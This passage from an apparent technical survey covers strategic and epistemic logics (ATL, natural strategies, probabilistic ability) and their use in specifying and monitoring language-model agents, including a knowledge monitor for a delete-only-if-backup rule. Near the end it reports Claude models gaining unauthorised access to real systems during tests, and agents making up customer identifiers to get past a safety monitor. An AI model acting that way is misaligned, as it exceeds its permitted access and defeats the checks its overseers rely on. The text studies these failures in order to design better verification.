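Their example has two robots and a machine with two output belts, A and B. At each step, a robot can stay where it is or move to the other belt, and the machine can send out a part on either belt. A part that arrives where there is no robot falls and breaks. Robot 1 sees which belt it is at, but not where robot 2 is. Robot 2 sees whether they are at the same belt, but not which one. Both start at belt A, and init is true only when both are there. This joint strategy protects every part:

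- Robot 1: always stay.
- Robot 2: if K₂ ¬init, stay; otherwise, move.

Robot 2 knows that init is false exactly when the robots are at different belts, so it moves once and then stays. The strategy has size 1 + 3 + 1 = 5, and no joint strategy of size 4 works.

These rules resemble a knowledge-based program, but their meaning is not circular, because the tests are evaluated over all states of the model, not just those that can occur when the robots follow the rules.

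Limiting the size also makes model checking easier. The table compares natural strategies with ordinary uniform ones on explicit models.

| Strategies | Memoryless | With recall |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform, any size | Δ₂P | undecidable for groups |
| Natural, k is part of the input | Δ₂P | PSPACE |
| Natural, k is fixed | P | Δ₂P |

If k is fixed, the number of memoryless natural strategies grows only polynomially with the number of propositions and actions. An algorithm can therefore try them all, although the exponent increases with k.

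With recall, the conditions are patterns of the whole history. Jamroga and colleagues give seven rules that take a rover through any loop-free maze, even if fog sometimes hides what is in front of it. The rules have size 101, and adding a basic proposition for "there is fog" roughly halves that without changing what the rover does. The measure therefore depends on the designer's vocabulary as well as on how hard the strategy is to follow.

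Limiting the size of strategies makes it harder to satisfy a requirement that users can achieve something, but easier to satisfy a requirement that attackers cannot. If ⟨⟨attacker⟩⟩≤10 F open is false, an attacker with a computer may still have a strategy of size 11 that achieves F open.

### Programs that work at every size

Dima and Jamroga (2023), in *Computationally Feasible Strategies*, limit how quickly a strategy's running time may grow with the size of the model, rather than limiting the size of the strategy itself. A fixed size limit would be arbitrary, since it could accept a coffee recipe with 10 symbols and reject one with 11. The designer gives an infinite family of models, such as a security system with longer and longer keys. A strategy is a program that reads the model and the agent's observations and outputs an action. The agents have the ability to achieve a goal if the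 same programs, one per agent, succeed in every model and run within a chosen complexity class.

One of their games, a variant of the one in Schobbens's NP-hardness proof, shows the difference between having a short strategy and being able to find it. An opponent picks one clause of a Boolean formula, and the player has to make that clause true without knowing which one it is. If the formula is satisfiable, the player can win by following a short list of truth values. But a single program that won every such game in polynomial time would also solve satisfiability in polynomial time, which is impossible unless P = NP.

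Dima and Jamroga call ability "adaptive" when the agents may use a different program for each model. This notion is relevant to an attacker who prepares a new attack whenever the keys get longer. A system can be safe from any single efficient program that would have to work at every key length, and still be open to a different efficient attack at each length.

This approach makes model checking undecidable, even for one agent with only one action. In the proof, each successive model in the family contains a longer part of a Turing machine's run, and the agent's goal is that the machine never halts. Checking whether the agent achieves this goal in every model therefore amounts to solving the halting problem.

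### Budgets and degrees of truth

A short strategy can still require more resources than the agents have. *When Natural Strategies Meet Fuzziness and Resource-Bounded Actions* (Aruta, Improta and colleagues, 2025) adds a resource budget b that agents cannot refill, and specifies how much of it each action uses. Its logic also replaces true and false with degrees between 0 and 1, so that a drone's position can be, say, 0.8 safe. "And" takes the lower of two degrees, "or" takes the higher, and "not" subtracts the degree from 1. The value of "A can keep φ true forever" is the lowest degree that φ reaches on any outcome, under the best strategy within the limits on length and resources.

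Checking memoryless strategies is still in P when k and b are fixed. When they are part of the input, the problem is Δ₂P-complete for memoryless strategies and in PSPACE for strategies with recall.

Aruta and colleagues describe the budget as a limit on the total cost along every path, but their tool appears to count the cost of each rule only once. In their case study, a drone with 5 units of energy has one rule for moving right, which costs 3, and another for ascending, which costs 2. The budget exactly covers applying each rule once, but moving right twice would take 6 units.

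The models have no indistinguishability relations, and the paper leaves knowledge operators for future work. Degrees of truth cannot represent an agent's uncertainty. Suppose we gave sick-A degree 0.7 and sick-B degree 0.3 because 70 per cent of patients have disease A and the rest have disease B. "The patient has both diseases" would then have degree 0.3, although its probability is 0.

### Ability with a given probability

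In probabilistic ATL, each combination of actions gives a probability for every possible next state. For agents with partial observation, Kurpiewski and colleagues define ⟨⟨A⟩⟩≥p γ to mean that A has a uniform strategy under which γ has probability at least p, whatever the other agents do. Strategies may be random, but an agent must then use the same probabilities in states it cannot tell apart.

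Suppose chance determines the patient's disease at Admission, with probability 0.7 for disease A and 0.3 for disease B. The doctor has no test and can treat the patient only once. The table shows the highest cure probability she can guarantee.

| State | Objective | Subjective |
|---|---|---|
| Admission | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| A | 1 | 0.5 |

At Admission, her best strategy is always to give treat-A. At A, the objective clause applies only to that state, where this strategy is certain to work. The subjective clause requires the strategy to reach the threshold from A and from B separately, so her best choice is to toss a fair coin, which gives probability 0.5 from each. The coin succeeds less often overall than always giving treat-A, but the clause does not weight the two states by their probabilities. A designer who wants the 0.7 to count should evaluate the formula at Admission.

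In Kurpiewski and colleagues' definition, only the members of A need uniform strategies, so "whatever the other agents do" includes strategies that depend on information those agents lack. Suppose a random number generator sets the one-digit code of the earlier vault. The probability that the vault stays closed is then 0, because the robber's strategy may depend on the code he cannot see, although a real robber would fail half the time. *Quantified Epistemic and Probabilistic ATL* (Schnoor, 2013) introduces a logic that can restrict opponents to uniform strategies, which gives 0.5 instead. The logic can also express that a group knows that a particular strategy succeeds with a given probability.

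Model checking for Schnoor's logic is undecidable with perfect recall. For memoryless strategies, its complexity lies between PSPACE and triply exponential time. Allowing random strategies can make model checking harder. According to *Natural Strategic Ability in Stochastic Multi-Agent Systems* (2024), model checking for a related logic, stochastic game logic, needs polynomial space if memoryless strategies are deterministic, but exponential space if they may be random.

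### How sure the doctor must be

Zamir and Moses prove that if a hospital requires 95 per cent of treatments to be correct, the doctor need only be 95 per cent sure on average, not each time. They define an agent's belief in φ as the probability of φ given the agent's local state. Their main theorem is that, under conditions given below, the probability that φ is true when the agent does α equals the agent's average belief in φ when it does α.

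Suppose the doctor now has a test that is right 95 per cent of the time for either disease. She tests each patient once and gives the treatment that matches the result. Let α be "treat as the test says" and φ be "the treatment matches the disease". Out of 1,000 patients, we would expect:

| Test result | Have disease A | Have disease B | Her belief that the treatment is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 665 | 15 | 665/680 ≈ 0.98 |
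| B | 35 | 285 | 285/320 ≈ 0.89 |

She cures 665 + 285 = 950 patients, a success rate of 0.95. Her average belief is the same, because 0.68 × 665/680 + 0.32 × 285/320 = 0.95. The theorem holds in general for the same reason. Her belief after each result is the success rate among patients with that result, so weighting the beliefs by how often the results occur gives the overall success rate.

The doctor therefore meets the hospital's requirement, although she is less than 95 per cent sure for nearly a third of her patients. If the hospital applied the requirement to each treatment separately, treat-A would pass and treat-B would fail. She could repeat the test after a result of B. If the errors are independent, a second B raises her belief in disease B to about 0.99. A result of A cancels the first B and returns her belief in disease A to its initial value of 0.7.

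An agent can meet a requirement to act correctly with a given probability even if its belief almost never reaches that threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.95, 95 per cent of patients have disease A, and 1 per cent of all patients have a visible mark that occurs only with disease A. A doctor who chooses treat-A for every patient is right 95 per cent of the time. She is certain that a patient has disease A when she sees the mark, but for the other 99 per cent of patients her belief is 0.94/0.99 ≈ 0.949, just below the threshold.

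However, the agent's belief can only rarely be far below the threshold. Zamir and Moses prove that if the success rate is at least 1 − ε², then the agent's belief is at least 1 − ε in at least a fraction 1 − ε of the cases where it acts. For a success rate of 99 per cent, ε is 0.1, so the agent must be at least 90 per cent sure at least 90 per cent of the time. If its doubt were greater than 0.1 in more than a tenth of cases, its average doubt would be greater than 0.01, which the success rate rules out.

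The theorem also shows that agents can improve a protocol by not acting when their belief is low. In the earlier firing example, Alice fires even when she learns from Bob's "No" that he will not. If she held back in that case, the probability that Bob fires when she does would rise from 0.99 to about 0.999. The doctor could raise her success rate to 0.98 by treating only patients with result A, but she would then leave 320 of the 1,000 patients untreated.

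The theorem assumes that the agent does α at most once in each run and that, given its local state, whether it acts is independent of whether φ is true. The independence condition holds if the local state determines whether the agent acts, or if φ depends only on what has happened so far. It fails if the agent does α with probability one half and φ is "the agent does not do α". Whenever the agent acts, its belief in φ is 0.5, but φ is false.

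Every choice in the system, including those of other agents, must also have a probability. But an ability formula covers everything the other agents might do. To combine the two, a designer has to fix the other agents' strategies and apply the theorem separately to each combination of strategies, because the same observation may justify different beliefs under different combinations.

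## Applying the specifications to learned and language-model agents

The agents in earlier examples had programs or lists of actions that a designer could write into the model. Nobody writes the program of a language-model agent. Such an agent is a loop in which software sends a text to a language model and the language model writes a reply. If the reply contains a command, such as "delete this file", the software runs it and adds the output to the text. What determines the next command is a very large set of numbers that came from training. (Below, "model" alone still means the mathematical model of the system.)

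A designer can model a language-model agent by assuming it may do anything its tools allow, or by estimating its behaviour from logs. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, describes a system of each kind. AgentVerify treats the language model as a component that may return any answer. ProbGuard uses recorded runs to estimate how likely each transition is.

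The permissive model contains every run that can occur and many that cannot. If no run in it causes harm, the real agent causes none either. Knowledge of plain facts also carries over, because removing runs leaves the agent with fewer possibilities to rule out. Ignorance may not carry over, because an observer who knows the agent's habits can rule out more runs. A secret that is safe in the permissive model may therefore leak in reality.

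The formula ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F φ means that agent a has a strategy that guarantees φ eventually holds, but it doesn't imply that training produced an agent that follows that strategy. A permissive model, in which the language model can write anything, is more useful when the language model is treated as the opponent. If ⟨⟨o⟩⟩G ¬harm holds in such a model, the overseer o has a strategy that prevents harm whatever the language model writes.

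### The context as local state

A language model's reply depends on its context, its trained weights and chance. The context is the text the model receives, including the user's instructions, the agent's earlier replies and the outputs of its tools. The weights are the same in every run, so they do not help the agent tell runs apart. The context is therefore the agent's local state. Stored notes are also part of this state if the software loads them automatically. If the agent has to open them first, opening them is an action.

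Contexts have a maximum length, so the software may delete the oldest part or replace it with a summary. In the terms used so far, this is a loss of recall. *Runtime Verification* proves a law for agents with perfect recall, where "once" again means "now or at some earlier moment":

K_a φ → G K_a once φ

An agent that knows φ will always know that φ was true at some time. The proof assumes that two histories that look the same to the agent now also looked the same at every earlier moment. This assumption can fail if the software deletes the output of a check, because a history in which the check found a backup may then look the same as one in which it found none.

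An agent with a complete context may still not know how much time has passed. The law assumes that every agent notices every step, even if it sees nothing else. *Runtime Verification* also describes an asynchronous version, in which an agent does not notice steps where it observes nothing. This version better fits a language-model agent whose context has no timestamps, because two neighbouring tool outputs may be a second or a week apart.

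### What the agent has, concludes and writes

Three statements about such an agent are easy to confuse:

- Its context settles that a backup exists (K_a backup).
- It concludes that a backup exists, and acts accordingly.
- It writes "I have confirmed that a backup exists".

An agent may have the result of a check in a long context and fail to use it. It may conclude that a backup exists because most projects have one. It may also write that a backup exists because reports of finished work usually include such a statement. The logic of knowledge covers only the first case. The algorithmic knowledge described earlier is closer to the second, since it depends on what a particular procedure works out.

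The written sentence stays in the context, and the agent rereads it at later steps. Whether it is evidence depends on when the agent writes such sentences. In the permissive model the agent might write anything, so the sentence adds no information beyond the tool outputs. If the software then deletes the tool output but keeps the sentence, the agent no longer knows what the output established, though it can still read the claim.

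The same applies to messages between agents. In *Before Agents Decide*, Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan (2026) point out that a summary passed from one agent to another may omit a claim's source or the fact that others disputed it. The receiver cannot recover the missing information by reasoning more.

### Deleting a file only if a backup exists

Suppose an agent may delete a file only if a backup exists:

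∀G(delete → backup)

By the Knowledge of Preconditions Principle, the agent must know that a backup exists when it deletes the file. Its replies are partly random, but this does not help, for the same reason that tossing a coin did not help the doctor.

Suppose also that a cleanup process may remove the backup at any step and that nothing creates a new one. The agent has a tool that reports whether the backup exists as of the moment the report arrives. The table compares three agents that are about to delete the file.

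| What the context contains | What may be true now | K_a backup | K_a once backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| A report, just arrived, that the backup exists | backup | true | true |
| The same report, followed by other work | backup or no backup | false | true |
| A user's message that there is a backup | backup or no backup | false | false |

The second agent still has everything in its context, including the report that proves there was a backup, but the rule is about whether there is a backup now. The third row assumes that the model includes runs in which the user is mistaken. Leaving them out would overstate what the agent knows, as leaving out disease B did for the doctor.

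All three agents might write the same sentence and issue the same command. On most days none of them would do any damage, so testing the outcome would rarely tell them apart.

The first agent obeys the rule, but the data may still be lost, because the cleanup process can remove the backup in the same step as the agent deletes the file, or at any later time. The designer probably wants ∀G(file ∨ backup), which checking alone can't guarantee once the file is gone. The agent needs a lock that stops the cleanup process from removing this backup. If the lock is in place before the check, the second agent's old report is also good enough.

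### A monitor for knowledge

A monitor is a program that follows a run as it happens. *Runtime Verification* shows how to build one that computes whether an agent knows φ from a model of the system and the agent's observations. Like the earlier algorithm for one agent with perfect recall, the monitor tracks the set of states the agent considers possible, but it updates this set only for the observations that arrive. It reports that the agent knows φ if φ is true at every state in the set. Two states are enough for the file example.

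| Step | What the agent sees | Possible states | Does it know there is a backup? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | nothing yet | backup, no backup | no |
| 1 | report: backup exists | backup | yes |
| 2 | output of an unrelated command | backup, no backup | no |
| 3 | report: backup exists | backup | yes |

The monitor may need a separate state for every such set if it is written out in full, but while it runs it has to store only the current one.

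The software could refuse to delete the file unless the last column is "yes". The monitor would then act like the pharmacist who released the doctor's drug only for the right patients. The agent may issue the command without knowing whether there is a backup, but the software deletes the file only when the monitor knows there is one. A monitor that keeps the full log may also know more than the agent, because the software has cut the agent's context. To compute what the agent knows, the monitor has to ignore log entries that are no longer in that context.

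A monitor can also evaluate a whole requirement. It returns "true" if the observations so far guarantee that the requirement holds, "false" if they rule it out, and "?" otherwise. For the rule about backups, the result is "?" as long as the file exists, because the agent may still break the rule. If the agent deletes the file at step 3, the result becomes "true", since it can delete the file only once. If it deletes the file at step 2, the result stays "?". A later report that the backup exists would settle the result, because nothing creates new backups.

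Instead of making the agent check again and again, a designer could have it receive an alert when the backup disappears. *Runtime Verification* proves a result about such alerts for an agent that has perfect recall and notices every step. For any delay D, these two conditions are equivalent:

- D steps after any removal, the agent knows that a removal has happened.
- After the first D steps, whenever no removal has happened, the agent knows that none had happened D steps ago.

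The first implies the second. Suppose nothing has removed the backup, but the agent considers possible another run in which something removed it at least D steps ago. In that run, the agent would have known about the removal D steps after it happened. The two runs have looked the same to the agent throughout, so it would have known about a removal in the actual run too, which is impossible because no removal happened there.

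If the backup existed at the start and alerts take at most ten steps to arrive, an agent that has received no alert knows that the backup existed ten steps ago. It doesn't know whether the backup still exists, so the lack of an alert does not by itself justify deleting the file.

### What a monitor adds to a model check

A model check covers every run of a model, while a monitor covers one run of the real system and can therefore establish what actually happened. Suppose the designer knows little about the cleanup process and so models it as able to act at any time. The model check will show that the data can be lost, but this may happen only in runs that never occur in the real system. A monitor can confirm that tonight's deletion was safe.

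The model check can also find a fault before the first file disappears. It can determine whether an agent will always learn of a removal in time, which no single run shows. It can evaluate abilities too, since what an agent did does not reveal what it could have guaranteed. And it can confirm that something will be true forever, which a monitor can rarely do.

A knowledge monitor still needs a model. *Runtime Verification* treats classical monitoring as the extreme case in which the model has one state and allows every event at every step. In that model, even a report that the backup exists doesn't prove that it does, because the model doesn't connect reports to what is on the disk. Such a monitor can enforce "check immediately before deleting", which mentions only events it observes, but not "delete only if you know there is a backup".

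### Acting in order to find out

Liu and colleagues argue that agents should judge whether their evidence is good enough for a decision before they make it. They distinguish three kinds of action that improve the evidence, which we can apply to the file:

- Acquiring evidence: run the check.
- Transforming evidence: sort a long log by time, so that the last removal is easy to see.
- Probing: restore the backup to a temporary folder to see whether it works.

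Acquiring information and probing can give the agent knowledge it lacked. Sorting a log adds no information, so it doesn't change what the agent knows in the logic (K_a), but it may help the agent reach a conclusion that already follows from its context.

Liu and colleagues use a standard rule from decision theory to choose among such actions. The agent subtracts each action's penalty from the expected value of the later decision, then takes the action with the highest result. Suppose that deleting the file is worth 1 if there is a backup and −100 if there is none, that leaving it is worth 0, and that checking carries a penalty of 0.1. The agent thinks a backup exists with probability 0.9. Deleting at once is worth 0.9 − 10 = −9.1, so without a check the agent should leave the file alone. Checking first is worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so it should check.

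If the probability is 0.9999, deleting at once is worth about 0.99 and checking first about 0.90. An agent following the rule would then delete without checking, which ∀G(delete → backup) does not permit. A designer who wants the strict requirement must impose it separately.

Liu and colleagues mainly object that the rule can rank only the actions the agent has. If the software offers no way to test a backup, the agent will not test one even with perfect estimates. They argue this point and propose a benchmark, but report no experiments of their own. They note that existing systems show the individual capabilities, but that none yet chooses among all three and justifies when to stop.

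### A false assumption about the surroundings

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which the company's Claude language models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during tests. The instructions described Claude's environment as a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected Claude to the open internet. Anthropic later scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

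This case matches the third row of the backup table, but with higher stakes. In a model where the test environment always works as intended, an agent told "this is a simulation" knows that it is in one. That model leaves out the actual run. Once the designer adds runs with a misconfigured network, the instruction is no longer enough to give the agent that knowledge, so Claude did not know that its targets were simulated.

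Missing information is only part of the explanation. According to Anthropic, the models also discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, and K_a does not describe such errors in what an agent concludes from its context. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), which Anthropic published when it knew of three of the four cases, blames a failure of operational security, motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. That diagnosis also covers a separate incident in testing by the UK AI Security Institute. A better network barrier would address only the first of these causes.

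A knowledge monitor built on the same false assumption would report that the agent knows everything if the agent received an answer that no simulated system could give. No state in the model would fit that answer, so the monitor's set of possible states would be empty, and every φ is trivially true at every state in an empty set. The correctness proof in *Runtime Verification* doesn't rule this out, because it covers only observations that the model allows. The monitor should therefore raise an alarm when the set is empty. The alarm would not go off if the simulation could imitate the internet perfectly, because the same observations would then fit both the simulation and the real internet.

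In *Logic-Driven Semantic Communication for Resilient Multi-Agent Systems*, Alshammari and Bennis (2026) build a test of this kind into the agents, which are devices in a communication network, not language models. Each agent stores an explicit set of situations it considers possible and predicts its next observation. If too many of its recent predictions are wrong, the agent revises the set. The requirements, written in a logic of time and knowledge, specify how quickly the agents must regain accurate knowledge after a disturbance and how long they must then keep it.

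### What existing tools check

Knowledge and ability operators are almost absent from current work on language-model agents. In the survey by Dantas and colleagues, temporal logic is the most common formal basis, used by 13 of the 38 studies. The survey describes linear-time and branching-time logics like those introduced earlier, with versions for continuous signals and for probabilities, but none has an operator for knowledge. Two of the studies verify systems of several agents, and neither uses ATL. One combines all the robots in a factory into a single automaton, and the other is AgentVerify. The survey's list is incomplete, since a repeat search in September 2026 found eleven more papers within its scope, including one that translates English into strategic formulas.

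Most of the tools either check a fixed workflow in advance or block single actions during a run. AgentProof checks workflows in advance, and 55 per cent of the 18 it was used on failed a requirement about human approval. It can check a workflow with 5,000 nodes in under a second, but it can't check a plan that the agent makes during a run. Tools that check such plans have handled between 5 and 30 actions.

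Blocking an agent's unsafe actions does not ensure that it completes its task. In one study of customer-service tasks, a monitor stopped up to 94 per cent of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5 per cent of tasks both safely and correctly. When the monitor blocked them, they made up customer identifiers to get past the checks. The study used two fairly small language models, and Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of the finding as very low.

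One suggested check compares every identifier with a list of valid ones, which no system in the survey does. This would catch most invented identifiers, but it wouldn't test whether the agent knows whose identifier it is using. A made-up number that happens to belong to another customer would pass. A requirement with a knowledge operator would reject that number unless the agent's context established that it belonged to the right customer.

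### From English to formulas

Few people who deploy agents can write ATL. *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (Aruta, Improta and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can write it for them. Two experts wrote 1,100 English requirements and paired them with formulas in ATL or its extension ATL\*, and three annotators reviewed them. The test used 218 of these pairs. The table shows the proportion of correct translations, with and without a few worked examples in the prompt.

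| Language model | No examples | With examples | With examples, after training on the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.69 | 0.86 | not tested |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.61 | 0.84 | not tested |
| Qwen-Coder, 7 billion parameters | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.84 |
| Qwen, 3 billion parameters | 0.15 | 0.37 | 0.80 |

After training on 765 examples, small language models that a company can run on its own machines did about as well as much larger ones. The best scores are too close to separate with so few test items. Newer models may do better.

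The hardest sentences to translate had two meanings. "Every rover can guarantee that it will never enter a hazardous area" may mean that each rover can do so alone, or that the rovers can do so together. The first meaning implies the second, because strategies that work whatever the others do can be combined. The second does not imply the first if the rovers have to avoid each other. A translation counted as correct only if it gave a formula for each meaning. On these 31 sentences, GPT-5.4 scored 0.68 and the trained Qwen-Coder 0.63, compared with 0.85 to 0.88 on the other sentences.

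These figures depend on how the answers are marked. Two correct formulas may use different names for the same fact, such as "discharged" and "patient_discharged", so Aruta and colleagues had language models judge whether each formula had the right meaning. They compared six of these judges with human experts on 598 answers, chosen to include many disputed ones. Llama-3.3-70B agreed with the experts on 82 per cent and became the main judge. GPT-5.4 agreed on only 57 per cent, mostly because it rejected harmless name changes.

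The translations contain no knowledge operators, which Aruta and colleagues leave for future work. But many requirements depend on what the agent knows. "Make sure there is a backup before you delete the file" could mean that a backup must exist, that the agent must know it exists, or that the agent must have run a check. The agent with the old report has run a check, and perhaps a backup exists, but the agent doesn't know that it does.

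### Neural networks as components

Some agents use a neural network for one task, such as reading a sensor, and an ordinary program for the rest. The network is a fixed mathematical function, so a tool can check it for every possible input. Many networks consist of units that compute max(0, z), where z is a weighted sum of the unit's inputs plus a constant. Each unit is either off, with output 0, or on, with output z, and in both cases its output is a linear function of its inputs.

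Suppose the doctor's test produces a colour x between 0 and 1. A network with one unit computes h = max(0, x − 0.4) and reports disease A if h > 0.2. The designer requires that it report disease A only when x is at least 0.5. If the unit is off, h is 0 and the network does not report disease A. If the unit is on, the network reports disease A only when x − 0.4 > 0.2, so x > 0.6. These two cases cover all of the infinitely many values of x, so the requirement holds. With n units there may be 2ⁿ cases, which is why large networks are hard to check.

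An agent that sees only the report has that report as its local state. When the network reports disease A, the calculation shows that the agent knows x > 0.6. Whether it knows that the patient has disease A depends on which patients produce such colours, and that cannot be determined by analysing the network.

Dantas and colleagues describe this kind of verification as mature, with industrial uses such as collision-avoidance networks for unmanned aircraft. They estimate that work on language-model agents is three to four years behind. They also see a structural difference, in that a language model produces text instead of a fixed list of numbers. Someone has to give a property such as "the reply does not mislead the user" the kind of exact meaning that "the output is at most 0.5" already has for a network.

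### Whether the method can scale

A requirement may depend on very few facts, which is the best reason for optimism. The backup monitor needs only two states, however large the language model is. A guarantee from the permissive model does not depend on the agent's training, so it still holds when a company replaces the language model with a newer one. The software can also log the whole context, giving designers a complete record of the agent's local state, which nobody has for a human doctor.

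By contrast, the permissive model often lets designers prove too little. If an agent can run any command on a computer, almost every harm is reachable, and ∀G ¬harm is false however the agent actually behaves. A more accurate model would have to describe how the agent reacts to its context. Language models process text in units called tokens. With a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, a context of only 1,000 tokens has 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible contents. Designers have to merge nearly all of these, and it is not obvious which differences they can ignore.

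Checking is harder with several agents. Dantas and colleagues note that checking ATL is undecidable for agents with partial observation and perfect recall, which they call the realistic case for language-model agents. The undecidability proof does not apply to an agent with a limited context and no other memory, because such an agent has finitely many local states. But no search through strategies can handle 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ local states, and the problem may become undecidable again for agents that can store unlimited notes.

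The method therefore seems most promising for agents that act through a few commands with well-defined effects, such as deleting a file, making a payment or releasing a drug. A designer can model those commands and the facts they depend on, and add a monitor that checks each command before it runs. For an agent with an unrestricted command line and internet access, nobody has a model of the environment accurate enough to determine what the agent knows.
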